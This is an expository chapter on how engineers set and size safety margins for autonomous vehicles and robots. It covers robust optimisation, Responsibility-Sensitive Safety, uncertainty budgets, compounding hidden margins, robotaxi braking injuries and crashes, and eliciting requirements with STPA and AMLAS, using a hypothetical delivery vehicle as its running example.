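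Robust optimisation, a branch of applied mathematics, does without probabilities. The designer specifies an uncertainty set U, the range of conditions against which the design must remain safe, and treats every member of it as something that could happen. NEOS Guide's *Robust Optimization* gives the basic step for a linear constraint aᵀx ≤ b, in which x is the design and a contains the uncertain quantities. The constraint holds for every a in U exactly when

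max over a in U of aᵀx ≤ b

so the designer only has to check the worst case. Stopping distance is not linear, but the same reasoning applies. If braking may be anywhere from 2 to 7 m/s² and reaction time anywhere from 0.5 to 0.8 seconds, the worst case is 2 m/s² with 0.8 seconds, and the vehicle may drive at up to 31 km/h.

That worst case combines the slipperiest road with the slowest reaction. If the designers can show that the vehicle reacts slowly only in heavy rain, when there is no ice, they can remove the combination from the set, and the limit rises to 33 km/h. The set's shape matters as well as its size, which is one reason the NEOS Guide lists several kinds, including ellipsoids, which exclude the corners where all the worst values occur together.

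The guarantee holds only for conditions included in the set. On black ice that allows braking of only 1 m/s², a vehicle travelling at 33 km/h needs about 45 metres to stop. The designers could extend the set to cover that, and then a child who steps out from behind a van 2 metres ahead. Even with braking of 2 m/s², including the child lowers the speed limit to about 7 km/h, a fast walk. Someone has to judge which worst cases are too far-fetched to include, because the mathematics doesn't determine this. A related rule, minimax regret, is often less severe because it compares each option with the best available alternative in each case.

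### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose an answer for road traffic, which they call Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. They start from the legal duty of care, under which a driver must take reasonable care not to harm others but need not prepare for everything that other people could possibly do. RSS turns "reasonable" into numerical limits. For a car following another in the same direction, the smallest safe gap is

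d_min = max{0, v_r ρ + ½ a_max,accel ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_max,accel)² / (2a_min,brake) − v_f² / (2a_max,brake)}

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula describes a bad case in which the front car brakes at a_max,brake, while the rear car accelerates at a_max,accel throughout its response time and then brakes at only a_min,brake. If the front car is stationary and the rear car does not accelerate, the formula reduces to vρ + v²/(2a_min,brake), the stopping distance at the start of this section. RSS thus protects against every member of a set, and its four parameters define the set's limits.

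Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a rear car which starts at a safe distance, and responds as required whenever the gap becomes too small, will never hit the car in front. The proof holds only while the front car brakes no harder than a_max,brake and does not roll backwards. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) presents a machine-checked proof of safety for motion along the lane. It also identifies the remaining problem of detecting, while the car is driving, whether such a proof applies to its current situation.

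The parameters control how cautiously the car drives. If a_max,brake, the hardest braking assumed for the car ahead, is set very high, few real cars will exceed it, but the rear car has to keep a long way back. If it is infinite, the rear car must treat every car ahead as stationary, and traffic cannot flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulation should fix reasonable values, and they allow different ones for wet roads, ice and snow.

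Some of the assumptions concern pedestrians, and these matter more to a delivery vehicle. In one example, a person standing in a residential street is assumed to accelerate and brake at no more than 2 m/s², with a delay of half a second, so a car only has to be able to stop 50 centimetres away from them. Another permitted assumption is that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked car will not suddenly cut into the vehicle's path. Without it, the vehicle could hardly drive past a row of parked vans at a useful speed. But the postal worker may know that children run out between the vans on one street every afternoon, which would make the assumption false there.

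### The problem of variable conditions

In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) examined the RSS formula under real road conditions and found one gap in the formula itself. It compares where the two cars finally stop, so if the rear car has better brakes, it can miss a collision that happens while both are still braking. The original proof assumes the rear car has weaker brakes, and Koopman and colleagues add a correction for when it does not.

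Their main criticism is that nobody knows the right parameter values, because the values keep changing. The front car may have new tyres or upgraded brakes and stop harder than expected. The rear car's brakes may be hot, worn or wet. Slopes and bends reduce the grip available for braking. Even on the same stretch of snowy road, one car may brake in cleared tyre tracks while the other brakes on ice just beside them.

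To show how much this matters, they calculated safe gaps for two cars that are both travelling at 90 km/h, with a response time of half a second. These are some of their results, with braking in units of g, the acceleration due to gravity:

| Rear car's braking | Gap if the front car brakes at 0.7 to 1 g | Gap if the front car may brake harder than 1 g |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 1 g | 40.5 m | 72.4 m |
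| 0.3 to 0.4 g | 100.1 m | 131.9 m |
| 0.05 to 0.1 g | 695.3 m | 727.2 m |

The gaps range from 1.4 metres, for a rear car with excellent brakes behind one with poor brakes, to 727.2 metres. The figures in the last column match the RSS formula when the front car stops instantly, so the 727.2 metres applies to a car on ice behind one that stops instantly. It results from setting no upper limit on the front car's braking and does not predict what a real car would do. The first column does not depend on this assumption, but the rear car's grip alone still changes the gap from about 40 metres to nearly 700. If a manufacturer used the icy-road gap everywhere, nobody would want to use the car, but using the dry-road gap everywhere would lose the safety guarantee on icy hills.

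The critics themselves give the fullest reply. They propose dividing the ODD into many small parts, called micro-ODDs, each with its own limits on grip, slope and other conditions. The car uses the worst case within its current micro-ODD instead of the worst case anywhere in the ODD. On the street with the parked vans, it would switch between 56, 49 and 33 km/h as the road changes. The critics were not wholly independent of RSS, because Weast worked at Intel, which owned Mobileye and supported the study.

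Using micro-ODDs is a good answer to the complaint that RSS makes cars too timid. Mobileye shared that concern, and its earlier follow-up, *Vision Zero* (2019), had already stated that safe distances should allow agile driving and not block traffic. Micro-ODDs deal less well with uncertainty, because they move it from the formula to the choice of micro-ODD. If a delivery vehicle mistakes an icy street for a dry one, its safety proof will be valid only for the dry street, and it may hit someone at 47 km/h.

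Koopman and colleagues accept this and propose that the car base its choices on probabilities. If it is near freezing after rain, the car should allow for patches of ice before it detects any, and if a ball rolls into the road, it should act as if a child will follow. They leave the mathematics of these choices to future work. They also note that separate micro-ODDs are useful only if the car can distinguish between them, which might require occasional brake tests. Their scheme combines two of the rules by pairing a worst-case guarantee within each micro-ODD with a probability that the car has picked the right one. Estimating that probability still requires data on how often a road that seems dry is not.

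### A budget of uncertainty

Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim, in *The Price of Robustness* (2004), look for a middle way between ignoring uncertainty and assuming that everything goes wrong at once. Each uncertain quantity has an expected value aⱼ and a largest deviation âⱼ. The designer also chooses a number Γ, the budget of uncertainty, which is how many of the quantities may reach their worst values together. For a whole number Γ and a design x, the constraint is

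Σ aⱼxⱼ + max over sets S of at most Γ quantities of Σ_{j in S} âⱼ|xⱼ| ≤ b

The extra term is the damage done by the worst Γ deviations. If Γ is 0, the design has no protection. If Γ equals the number of uncertain quantities, the design is safe even when all of them reach their worst values.

At 39 km/h, the delivery vehicle stops in about 14 metres on a dry, level road. Suppose wet leaves can add up to 4 metres, a downhill slope 3, late detection 3, worn brakes 2 and a heavy load 2, and that these effects are additive. With all five at their worst, the vehicle needs 28 metres to stop, so protecting against all of them rules out 39 km/h on a street with 25 metres of visibility. If Γ, the number of effects assumed to be at their worst together, is 3, the three largest add 10 metres. The vehicle then needs 24 metres to stop, so it may drive at 39 km/h on that street.

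Bertsimas and Sim tested the method on a packing problem. They had 200 items, each with a value and a weight, and had to choose the most valuable selection that would fit within a weight limit of 4,000. Each item's true weight could differ from its expected weight by up to 10%. Some of their results were:

| Budget Γ | Value of the selection | Loss of value | Upper bound on the chance of exceeding the limit |
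|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,592 | None | About 1 in 2 |
| 36.8 | 5,506 | 1.54% | 0.57% |
| 82 | 5,408 | 3.29% | 5 in a billion |
| 200 | 5,283 | 5.5% | Zero |

A fractional budget lets one more item deviate partially. Giving up 1.54% of the value brings the risk below 1%, while eliminating the risk means giving up another 4%. In this problem, most of the value given up for full protection guards against extremely unlikely cases.

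These terms are so good partly because the errors in the 200 items are independent and equally likely to go either way, so they largely cancel out. The delivery vehicle has only five effects. With a budget of 3, Bertsimas and Sim's tighter formula then gives an upper bound of 6/32, or about 19%, on the chance of exceeding the limit, which is far too weak to support a safety claim. Even this bound assumes that each effect is as likely to shorten the stop as to lengthen it, which is plainly untrue of wet leaves.

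The effects may not be independent either. Wet leaves and late detection tend to occur together on dark November mornings, as someone who walks the lanes then could tell the designers. If the designers know this, they should treat the pair as a single effect of 7 metres. With Γ still at 3, the worst three effects now add 7, 3 and 2 metres. The total rises to 26 metres, so the vehicle has to slow down even though its physics has not changed.

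### A margin on the domain

All four rules so far put a margin on a quantity, such as stopping distance, within the permitted conditions. Designers can also put a margin on the domain by designing the system for a wider range of conditions than it is permitted to enter. The delivery vehicle's ODD allows rain of up to 5 mm per hour. If a shower can strengthen from 5 to 8 mm per hour in the three minutes the vehicle takes to recognise the limit and find somewhere to park, the vehicle could still be driving when the rain reaches 8 mm per hour. A few extra metres of stopping distance, added for rain of 5 mm per hour, may not help then, because water on the lens could hide a pedestrian completely.

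The designers could build and test the vehicle for 8 mm of rain per hour while permitting only 5. Or they could set it to start parking at 2 mm per hour, a stricter working limit like the one for Hawkins and colleagues' drone. Both give a margin of 3 mm per hour. Building for heavier rain takes more engineering effort, while parking early means fewer deliveries on every drizzly day.

Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, give an invented example of an AI assistant that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. Its recommendations get worse when the data are near the edge of the range it was designed for. They suggest either warning the controller at the edge, which may be hard to detect, or extending the operational design domain (ODD) by a "safety margin" around the conditions the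 designers expect. They caution that checking whether an ODD is right remains an open research question, so nobody can yet be sure that a margin around it is wide enough.

Only one function may need to work in the wider domain. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) considers an automated car that reaches a construction site outside its ODD and asks a remote operator to drive it through. If the connection fails halfway, the operator loses control of the car in a place the automated driver was not designed for. Braking in a straight line may cause a car behind to run into it. Brettin and colleagues propose a separate system that only brings the car safely to a stop, and they would allow remote driving only where that system works. It has to handle construction sites even though the automated driver does not.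 Stopping safely is a smaller task than driving, so this may be easier than widening the whole ODD. The paper illustrates the idea with a worked use case rather than road trials.

A margin on the domain is easy to define for rain, because 8 mm per hour is clearly further out than 5. The weekly market has no such scale. The designers could train the detector on people in unusual clothing, although the ODD mentions only ordinary pedestrians, and this might protect the trader in the vegetable costume. But someone would first have to suggest widening the domain to include unusual clothing.

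## What over-specified margins cost

If the delivery vehicle keeps to its icy-road speed all year, it makes fewer deliveries on every dry day. The designers would know why, because they chose to assume ice. An over-specified margin is harder to find when several people have each added an allowance without telling the others.

### How hidden margins accumulate

A British hospital's boiler upgrade ended up with about four times the capacity it needed. Jones, Eckert and Gericke (2018), in *Margins Leading to Over-Capacity*, used interviews, project documents and a model of the design process to explain how this happened. They think it likely that people added margins out of habit, without considering whether the margins applied. Jones and Eckert's *Overdesign in Building Services* separates the margins that were already in the regulatory, clinical and contractual requirements from those that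 engineers added during design to allow for contingencies and uncertainties.

Eight successive margins of 20% multiply to a factor of about 4.3 (1.2⁸). A consultant might allow for an unusually cold winter, a manager might allow for a new ward, and the contractor might then buy the next size up. Each could defend their own 20%, even though the total sounds like a blunder, and nobody would see that total unless someone had kept a record of it.

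The hospital pays for the extra capacity when it buys the boilers and again when it maintains them. Boilers that run far below their rated output also tend to waste fuel, so a hospital that buys efficient models to meet an energy target may lose part of the saving. Other building systems have the same problem. In *Understanding the Embedded Carbon Challenges of Building Service Systems*, Hein, Jones and Eckert (2021) modelled a hospital's cooling system to work out how much oversizing adds to its carbon footprint, from both running and making the equipment. *Barriers Leading to Building Services Overdesign* (Jones and Eckert, 2023) identifies uncoordinated margins at different stages of a project as a key cause of oversizing across the National Health Service.

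Eckert also worked with the truck manufacturer Volvo between 2013 and 2018. For *Design margins in industrial practice* (2020), Eckert, Isaksson and colleagues interviewed experienced engineers about the chassis and then the cooling system, and checked their analysis with engineers at the aerospace company GKN. Volvo's requirements writers add safety factors because customers may overload a truck or misuse it in ways nobody at the company has imagined. They pass the resulting figure to the designers without explaining how they reached it. The designers know it includes some allowance, but not how much or for what, and some add more for extreme use.

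Designers also add margins to protect their own work. Other parts of the truck usually turn out heavier or hotter than planned, and a designer with no reserve has to start again. "You are more or less stupid if you don't perform overdesign initially," one engineer told the researchers. Designers have good reason not to disclose a reserve, because another team may take it.

Testing seldom exposes the excess. Prototypes are expensive, so the company usually stops testing once a part meets its requirement. An engineer explained that a part that passes might have a margin of 1% or 150%. If the requirement already contains a hidden allowance, even a part that only just passes is over-designed for its real use. Suppliers may also hold back some performance so that they can sell the same part for the next model. Simulating a part until it breaks adds no cost, and Eckert and colleagues recommend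 this for finding margins that physical tests miss.

Sharing parts between trucks adds further excess. Volvo uses only two sizes of cooling fan, which it selects for the worst case, such as a fully loaded truck climbing a long slope in extreme heat. In one example, the calculation called for a fan 63 cm across and the next available size was 68 cm. The company also uses the same fan in brands whose trucks generally carry lighter loads.

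The truck study covers one company, whose own engineers chose the interviewees, and does not calculate the total margin on any part. It therefore explains how people come to allow for the same thing twice, but not how much this costs. The boiler study gives a figure for the total margin, but only a probable account of how it arose.

### The arithmetic of compounding

Margins can compound even if nobody allows for the same thing twice. Suppose the delivery vehicle typically needs 10 metres to brake, and that road grip, brake wear and load each multiply this distance by an uncertain factor. Each factor is typically 1 and follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows the familiar bell curve. The standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.3. A road surveyor, a brake supplier and the fleet's operator each supply one factor. They all cautiously give its 95th percentile, the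 value it exceeds only 5% of the time, which is

e^(1.645 × 0.3) ≈ 1.64

The designers multiply the three together and get about 4.4, so they allow 44 metres for braking. If the factors are independent, however, they will rarely all be high at once. The logarithm of their product has a standard deviation of 0.3 × √3, or about 0.52, and the product's true 95th percentile is

e^(1.645 × 0.52) ≈ 2.35

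A distance of 23.5 metres would therefore be enough 95% of the time. The designers have allowed about 1.9 times as much. The true distance exceeds their allowance in about one case in 460, which is a level of protection nobody asked for.

For n such factors with a log standard deviation of σ, the allowance exceeds the true 95th percentile by a factor of

e^(1.645σ(n − √n))

With σ at 0.3, this gives:

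| Independent factors | Percentile actually reached | Allowance compared with the true 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95th | The same |
| 2 | 99th | 1.3 times |
| 3 | 99.8th | 1.9 times |
| 5 | 99.99th | 3.9 times |

The excess depends heavily on how uncertain each factor is. If σ is 0.1, three factors still reach the 99.8th percentile, but the allowance is only about 23% too large.

The size of the excess also depends on whether the three factors are independent. If they always rise and fall together, the product of their 95th percentiles is exactly the 95th percentile of the product, and there is no excess. If a heavy load also wears out the brakes, for example, the excess would be smaller than if the factors were independent. The designers should therefore find out whether the factors are linked before they remove any margin.

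A simple remedy is for everyone to pass on a typical value and a spread, without a margin, so that one person can combine them and add a single margin at the end. Designers who have no distributions can instead use a budget of uncertainty, which limits how many quantities are assumed to reach their worst values together. Both methods require people to disclose the margins they have been keeping in reserve.

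### Fixed distances between robots and people

In a factory, an over-specified margin can stop work altogether. A robot arm that shares a space with people may have to stop whenever someone comes within a set distance. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for such robots published in 2016, calculates that distance by adding up everything that could bring the person and the robot together before the robot stops. For steady speeds, it is

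S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C + Z

The person approaches at speed v_h throughout the robot's reaction time T_r and stopping time T_s. The robot moves at speed v_r while it reacts, then travels a distance B while it brakes. C allows for a hand or arm that passes the sensor before being detected, and Z covers errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. If nothing measures the person's speed, engineers normally assume 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk.

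A robot that moves at up to 1.5 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 5 m/s², with 0.3 metres for C and Z together, must stay about 1.32 metres from anyone at full speed. A fixed rule would apply that distance even when the robot is moving slowly. Under a dynamic rule, the robot recalculates the distance as its speed changes, and slows down as a person approaches. It needs only 1 metre at about 1.03 m/s and 0.7 metres at 0.5 m/s.

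Suppose someone works 1 metre from the robot for 20 minutes of every hour. Under the fixed rule, the robot stands idle for all 20 minutes. Under the dynamic rule, it works at about 69% of full speed during that time, so it loses the equivalent of just over 6 minutes of work. Both rules protect the person equally, because both assume the same brisk walk towards the robot. The fixed rule therefore loses the other 14 minutes to a margin that the situation did not require.

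These inputs are invented, and a real workshop would save less if people rarely came that close or if the job involved little fast movement. The dynamic rule also needs a sensor that measures the person's distance well enough to protect them. If the sensor's possible error were 30 cm larger, the robot could move at only about 0.5 m/s with someone 1 metre away, and much of the benefit would be lost.

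### The freezing robot

A robot can be so cautious that it cannot find a way forward. Pete Trautman and Andreas Krause described this as the "freezing robot problem" in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010). To cross a crowd, an ordinary planner predicts where each person will be, adds a margin for uncertainty around each prediction, and looks for a path that avoids all of these regions. The further ahead it predicts, the larger the regions become. In a dense enough crowd, they cover every path forward, and the robot stops or takes needless detours.

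Two people, each 0.6 metres wide, walk side by side down a corridor 4 metres wide, with their centres 1 metre from the nearer wall. A robot 0.6 metres wide comes the other way. The gap between the people is 1.4 metres, which is ample. But if the planner widens each person's region by 10 cm on either side for every second it looks ahead, the gap shrinks by 20 cm per second. More than four seconds ahead, the gap is narrower than the robot, and the planner finds no way through.

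Trautman and Krause argue that better prediction isn't enough, even though it would keep the regions small. If the two people walk shoulder to shoulder, a perfect forecast of their present course leaves no gap for the robot. A human walker would still get through, because people make room for one another. The planner relies on a mistaken domain assumption that people will carry on as if the robot were not there. Trautman and Krause replaced it with a joint prediction of everyone's path, including the robot's, which gives a low probability to paths that come too close together. The robot can then plan to move forward based on the prediction that people will move aside a little, as they do for each other.

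Trautman and Krause first tested a planner that expects people to make way for the robot on recordings of pedestrians, who could not react to it. *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2015) describes 488 later runs that they and two colleagues made with a real robot in a university cafeteria. A planner that did not expect cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as their best cooperative planner. In those crowds, at least, assuming that people would never give way did not make them safer.

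The delivery vehicle still shouldn't drive into the weekly market and trust people to step aside. A cafeteria robot is small and slow, so a person who fails to make room for it risks only a bruise. The assumption that people will cooperate may also be false for a toddler, or for a trader whose costume blocks their side vision.

### Harm from needless braking

Automated vehicles usually respond to uncertainty by braking, which can endanger whoever is behind. Suppose the delivery vehicle is travelling at 44 km/h with a car 10 metres behind it, whose driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. The vehicle brakes at 7 m/s² for an obstacle that isn't there. Even if the driver then brakes just as hard, the car hits the vehicle at a closing speed of about 38 km/h. Many drivers follow too closely, as this driver did, so a designer has to treat that as part of the operating domain.

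A vehicle with some margin in its stopping distance can briefly delay full braking. At 44 km/h on a dry road with 25 metres of clear view, it could wait about two-thirds of a second and still stop in time. If it brakes at only 2 m/s² while it takes another look, the driver behind still has nearly 7 metres to spare. A generous distance margin therefore lets the designers be less cautious about when the vehicle should brake hard.

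The people inside can also be hurt. In August 2026, the news site TechCrunch published an investigation about test drivers at the robotaxi companies Waymo and Zoox, based on records from OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency. Richman's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (2026) reports at least 24 injuries in 2024 and 2025, some of which kept people off work for months. The injuries included sprains, back pain and whiplash, and many involved hard braking or a quick change of direction, according to Estrada's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* (2026). In some cases the vehicle braked hard for no clear reason, according to Mogg's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* (2026).

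Not all of these injuries can be blamed on excessive margins. Richman reports that one happened when a vehicle braked for real children. Others may come from software faults. Zoox contractors told TechCrunch that the company's software sometimes shut down and stopped the car suddenly, according to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*. The same article lists nonexistent debris as a frequent cause of sudden braking, which is much closer to a margin set too wide. It also mentions research at the University of California, Irvine, in which automated vehicles often made dangerous stops for harmless objects beside the road.

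The records do not show how common such injuries are. OSHA requires companies to report only some of them, and Estrada points out that the number rose as the companies, Waymo in particular, drove more test miles. Without knowing the miles driven with each kind of vehicle and software, nobody can calculate a rate or tell whether the braking has improved.

Crash reports give a better view of what happens outside the car. In Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a journalist examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved driverless Waymos and either injured someone or set off an airbag. In 48 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, but in half of those the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light, as any car would. Other drivers caused most of the 78 crashes. When the Waymos did make mistakes, it was almost always by being too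 cautious.

The clearest case happened in October 2025 near the Golden Gate Bridge. A routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it was not qualified to use, and it stopped in the right-hand lane about 30 metres past the entrance ramp. Four vehicles got round it. After more than two minutes, a fifth tried to pass and hit a pickup truck in the next lane. The truck broke through a railing and fell over 15 feet to the road below. Two people in it complained of back pain. The Waymo stopped, as many designs prescribe at the edge of their operational design domain (ODD), but that lane was a dangerous place to stop.

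In two other crashes, a vehicle rear-ended a Waymo that may have braked for a hazard that did not exist, which is called phantom braking. The evidence is thin because the descriptions come from Waymo's own reports. In one, Waymo wrote that the car stopped for a possible emergency vehicle, which may not have been there. In the other, it gave no reason.

A rule that guards against one hazard can also make another worse. In Arizona, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, which braked hard, ran over his foot and then stayed on it for more than eight minutes. Understanding AI suggests that the car may have stayed still because of a 2023 crash, in which a robotaxi from Waymo's rival Cruise hit a woman whom another car had thrown into its path, then pulled over and dragged her about 20 feet. Engineers who studied that incident would have had good reason to keep a vehicle still after a crash. Whether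 it is safer to stay still or move depends on what is under the wheels, and a wider margin in either direction does not provide that information.

Even with these bad stops, Waymo estimates that its cars have 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries than people driving in the same cities, and 92% fewer that injure pedestrians. These are the company's own figures, but Understanding AI found the crash reports consistent with them. The caution that causes some bad stops may well have prevented many worse crashes, but nobody has measured the two effects separately.

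However, comparisons of this kind can easily miss the harm from hard braking. A passenger who hurts their neck when a car stops short has not been in a crash if nothing touches the car. The comparisons can also omit minor injuries from collisions. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, includes only crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police, and usually leaves out those in which someone complained of pain but left the scene. This is a sensible way to match the records of human drivers, but it would exclude many of the sprains in the OSHA data.

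### When a large margin is worth keeping

The truck engineers had good arguments for their margins. If Volvo offers a new engine that has to run cooler, an oversized fan may already be sufficient, so the company doesn't have to redesign the cooling system. A new wiring harness uses only about two-thirds of its connections, and the rest are for a later generation of trucks, perhaps with hybrid engines. Removing spare capacity near the end of a project makes the current truck cheaper, but Eckert and colleagues warn that the next one may cost much more to develop.

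A margin can also protect against causes that nobody has listed, as the delivery vehicle's spare stopping distance does with spilt oil. A designer who trims every margin to fit the known conditions removes this protection too, and the trimming will seem to have no downside until something unexpected happens.

The strongest reason for a large margin is that too little often costs far more than too much. A result from stock control, known as the newsvendor rule, makes this exact. Let u be the cost of each metre by which the vehicle's stopping allowance falls short of what it needs, and o the cost of each metre of excess. Adding another metre is worthwhile as long as the chance of needing it, multiplied by u, is greater than the chance of not needing it, multiplied by o. The best allowance is therefore the one at which

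P(need ≤ allowance) = u / (u + o)

If a metre too few is 19 times as bad as a metre too many, the designers should choose the 95th percentile. The three cautious people above arrived at the 99.8th, which is right only if a shortfall is roughly 460 times as bad. A shortfall that means hitting a child may easily be that bad or worse. An allowance that looks wasteful compared with the 95th percentile may then be about right, although the designers would have reached it by accident.

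Margins that are too small also carry risk. In January 2026, a Waymo in Santa Monica hit a child near an elementary school during drop-off time, after braking from 17 to 6 mph. The car was within the 25 mph limit, and Waymo maintains that a human driver could not have stopped as quickly. But it was only 40 feet from a 15 mph zone, and Understanding AI leaves open whether it should have been more cautious. Driving more slowly on that street at that hour would have delayed its passengers by a few seconds.

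The newsvendor rule requires a probability distribution for conditions that the designers may never have measured, and it treats excess as a waste of only money or time. But needless braking may injure the driver behind, so the designers have to weigh that risk against the risk to the pedestrian. If they give more weight to missed pedestrians without counting the people whom a false alarm can hurt, the vehicle will brake far too readily.

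Excess margin is most worth keeping when it costs little to maintain, does not endanger anyone else and would be expensive to add later. Spare connections in a wiring harness would meet all three conditions, as would stronger brakes on the delivery vehicle, provided the vehicle does not brake at full force on weak evidence. The case is weaker for extra weight, which burns fuel on every trip, and weaker still for a rule that makes the vehicle stop abruptly whenever its detector is unsure.

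Someone should also be able to say what the excess is for. A Centre for Digital Built Britain project on hospital buildings set out to develop a prototype tool for recording what each system can do, its peak load and the reason for every margin. With such a record, an engineer could remove the allowance for a ward that the hospital never built and keep the one for a cold winter. The record would not show how much discomfort patients would accept on the coldest night, or how likely the ward was to be built. The people who run the hospital and those who use it have to answer those questions.

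## Eliciting requirements from users and other affected people

The delivery vehicle's designers need to learn what happens on the town's streets and which risks the people there would accept. They will often need to ask different people about each. The postal worker knows where wet leaves collect but has no special right to decide how much risk a child on that lane should bear. The child's parents have a better claim to decide that, though they may never have noticed the leaves.

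The designers should therefore interview people who regularly see the conditions and people who would suffer if the vehicle handled those conditions badly. Street cleaners see the conditions every morning. Wheelchair users may find the pavement blocked, and drivers behind the vehicle may run into it when it brakes. Fire crews belong to both groups.

Requirements are likely to overlook anyone the designers don't consult, much as training data can underrepresent some people. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) mentions a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure. Men made up 93.6% of the patients in its training data, although doctors would use the model for women as well. If the vehicle's designers interview only people who work in the town on weekdays, they may never hear about a Saturday market.

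### Scenarios, ranges and reasons

A general question such as "What are the pedestrians like here?" tends to get a general answer. It usually works better to ask about a specific occasion, such as the last time a van caused trouble on this street, and to find out where it stood, who was trying to get past and what they did. A trader describing the last market day may well mention a colleague in a vegetable costume. The interviewer can then change one detail at a time, such as the weather or the time of day, and ask what would have happened.

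Designers need to take more care when they ask for numbers, because people may add a safety margin without saying so. Suppose the designers ask a street cleaner how much room the vehicle should leave for her cart. She needs 2 metres on most days, but she will get the blame if her figure turns out too low, so she asks for 4. The designers assume she needs 4 metres and add their own margin. They would learn more by asking how much room she used on an ordinary day and on the tightest day she remembers, and what made that day so tight. If she says the bins had not been emptied, the designers can look up how often that happens.

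Reasons also reveal which conditions occur together, as wet leaves and late detection do on dark November mornings.

### One interview about ice

One of the vehicle's routes uses a service road behind a shopping arcade, where parked vans limit sight to 25 metres. The designers have allowed for ice, so they limit the vehicle to 33 km/h there instead of the 49 km/h that a wet road would permit. They interview the site manager, who tells them not to worry about ice because her staff close the road when it freezes.

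If this is true, ice on that road is outside the operating domain, and the designers could raise the limit to 49 km/h. If it is false, a vehicle travelling at 49 km/h on ice would still be moving at about 38 km/h when it reached a person 25 metres ahead.

The manager's answer is a domain assumption about what her staff will do, and the vehicle cannot enforce it. The interviewer asks how the closure works. A supervisor inspects the road at six each morning, but the vehicle's first delivery is at half past five. Vehicles with a pass can use another gate, which the staff sometimes forget to lock. Last winter the road also froze one afternoon after a pipe burst. The designers can make the vehicle wait until the supervisor has reported the road clear, and they can refuse it a pass for the other gate, but the burst pipe is harder to deal with.

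They should then check the manager's account against records. Suppose the gate log and a road thermometer show that the staff closed the road on all 30 icy mornings of the past two winters. Even if the mornings were independent, this record is compatible, at 95% confidence, with the staff failing to close the road on up to 9.5% of icy mornings.

Whether that is good enough depends on the target. The designers earlier assumed that 0.2% of emergency stops would happen on ice. If they accept one failed stop in 1,000, the closure has to prevent just over half of the icy stops, and the 30 mornings are ample evidence. If they accept only one in 100,000, it has to prevent 99.5% of them. To show that, they would need about 600 icy mornings without a failure, which would take 40 years at 15 a winter.

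An independent safeguard could make up the difference. If a road-temperature sensor also keeps the vehicle out and misses no more than one icy morning in 20, the staff and the sensor together would miss at most about 0.48% of icy mornings. But as with Mobileye's paired subsystems, this holds only if the failures are independent, and both could miss a patch of ice from a burst pipe. The manager's claim is a good reason to collect the records, but the designers should keep the lower limit until they have them.

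### Tracing hazards with STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a systematic way to work through the scattered scenarios that interviews produce. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed it from the idea that accidents can come from unsafe control even when every part works. Analysts first agree with stakeholders on the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then diagram the commands and feedback that pass between the people and components of the system. Next, they examine how each command could be unsafe, and finally they work out why that might happen.

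Suppose there is a fire on the high street. The loss is a death because the fire crew arrived late, and the hazard is a delivery vehicle in the crew's way. The diagram includes the automated driver, a remote operator who can instruct it, and a firefighter who is directing traffic by hand. STPA considers four ways in which a command can be unsafe. For the command to stop, they might be:

| How the command is unsafe | Example |
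|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is necessary | The vehicle drives past a firefighter's raised hand |
| It causes the hazard | The vehicle stops across the fire station's exit |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The vehicle stops after it has driven over a hose |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon | The vehicle stays in the lane while the crew tries to reach the remote operator |

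A designer who thinks stopping is the safe response might notice only the raised hand. The other rows show how a rule such as "stop when unsure" can obstruct the people it should protect.

The analysts then look for causes. The vehicle may have stayed in the lane because its software did not recognise the firefighter's signal to move on, or because the firefighter could not find the operator's telephone number. Better software would fix only the first problem.

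STPA can begin before anyone has built the system, unlike the obstacle analysis in REAL, which begins with failures in simulation. But it depends just as much on what the analysts know. If nobody tells them that firefighters direct traffic by hand, they will leave firefighters out of the diagram.

### Turning answers into measurable requirements with AMLAS

A firefighter may say that the vehicle has to notice the crew in good time, but an engineer cannot test a detector against that. AMLAS, the University of York's method for assuring machine learning, starts with a safety requirement for the whole system and derives requirements for the learned component and its data.

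Hawkins and colleagues start one example with the requirement that, when a car is 50 metres from a crossing, its detector must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct positions. They translate "correct position" into a size limit: the box that the detector draws around a person may be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that fits. The detector must also meet performance requirements, such as placing a feature within 5 pixels of its true position and detecting people with an accuracy of at least 0.93. Its robustness requirements include detecting a person in any pose and throughout the range of lighting in which the system will operate.

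The data need requirements too, and AMLAS sorts these into relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. For the fire crew, relevance might mean images taken from the height of the vehicle's camera, and completeness might mean images of smoke, flares and hoses by day and night. To make the labels accurate, the designers would have to state whether a firefighter half hidden by a fire engine counts as a person. Balance matters because a detector could detect 93% of people overall and still miss most of those wearing helmets and breathing gear.

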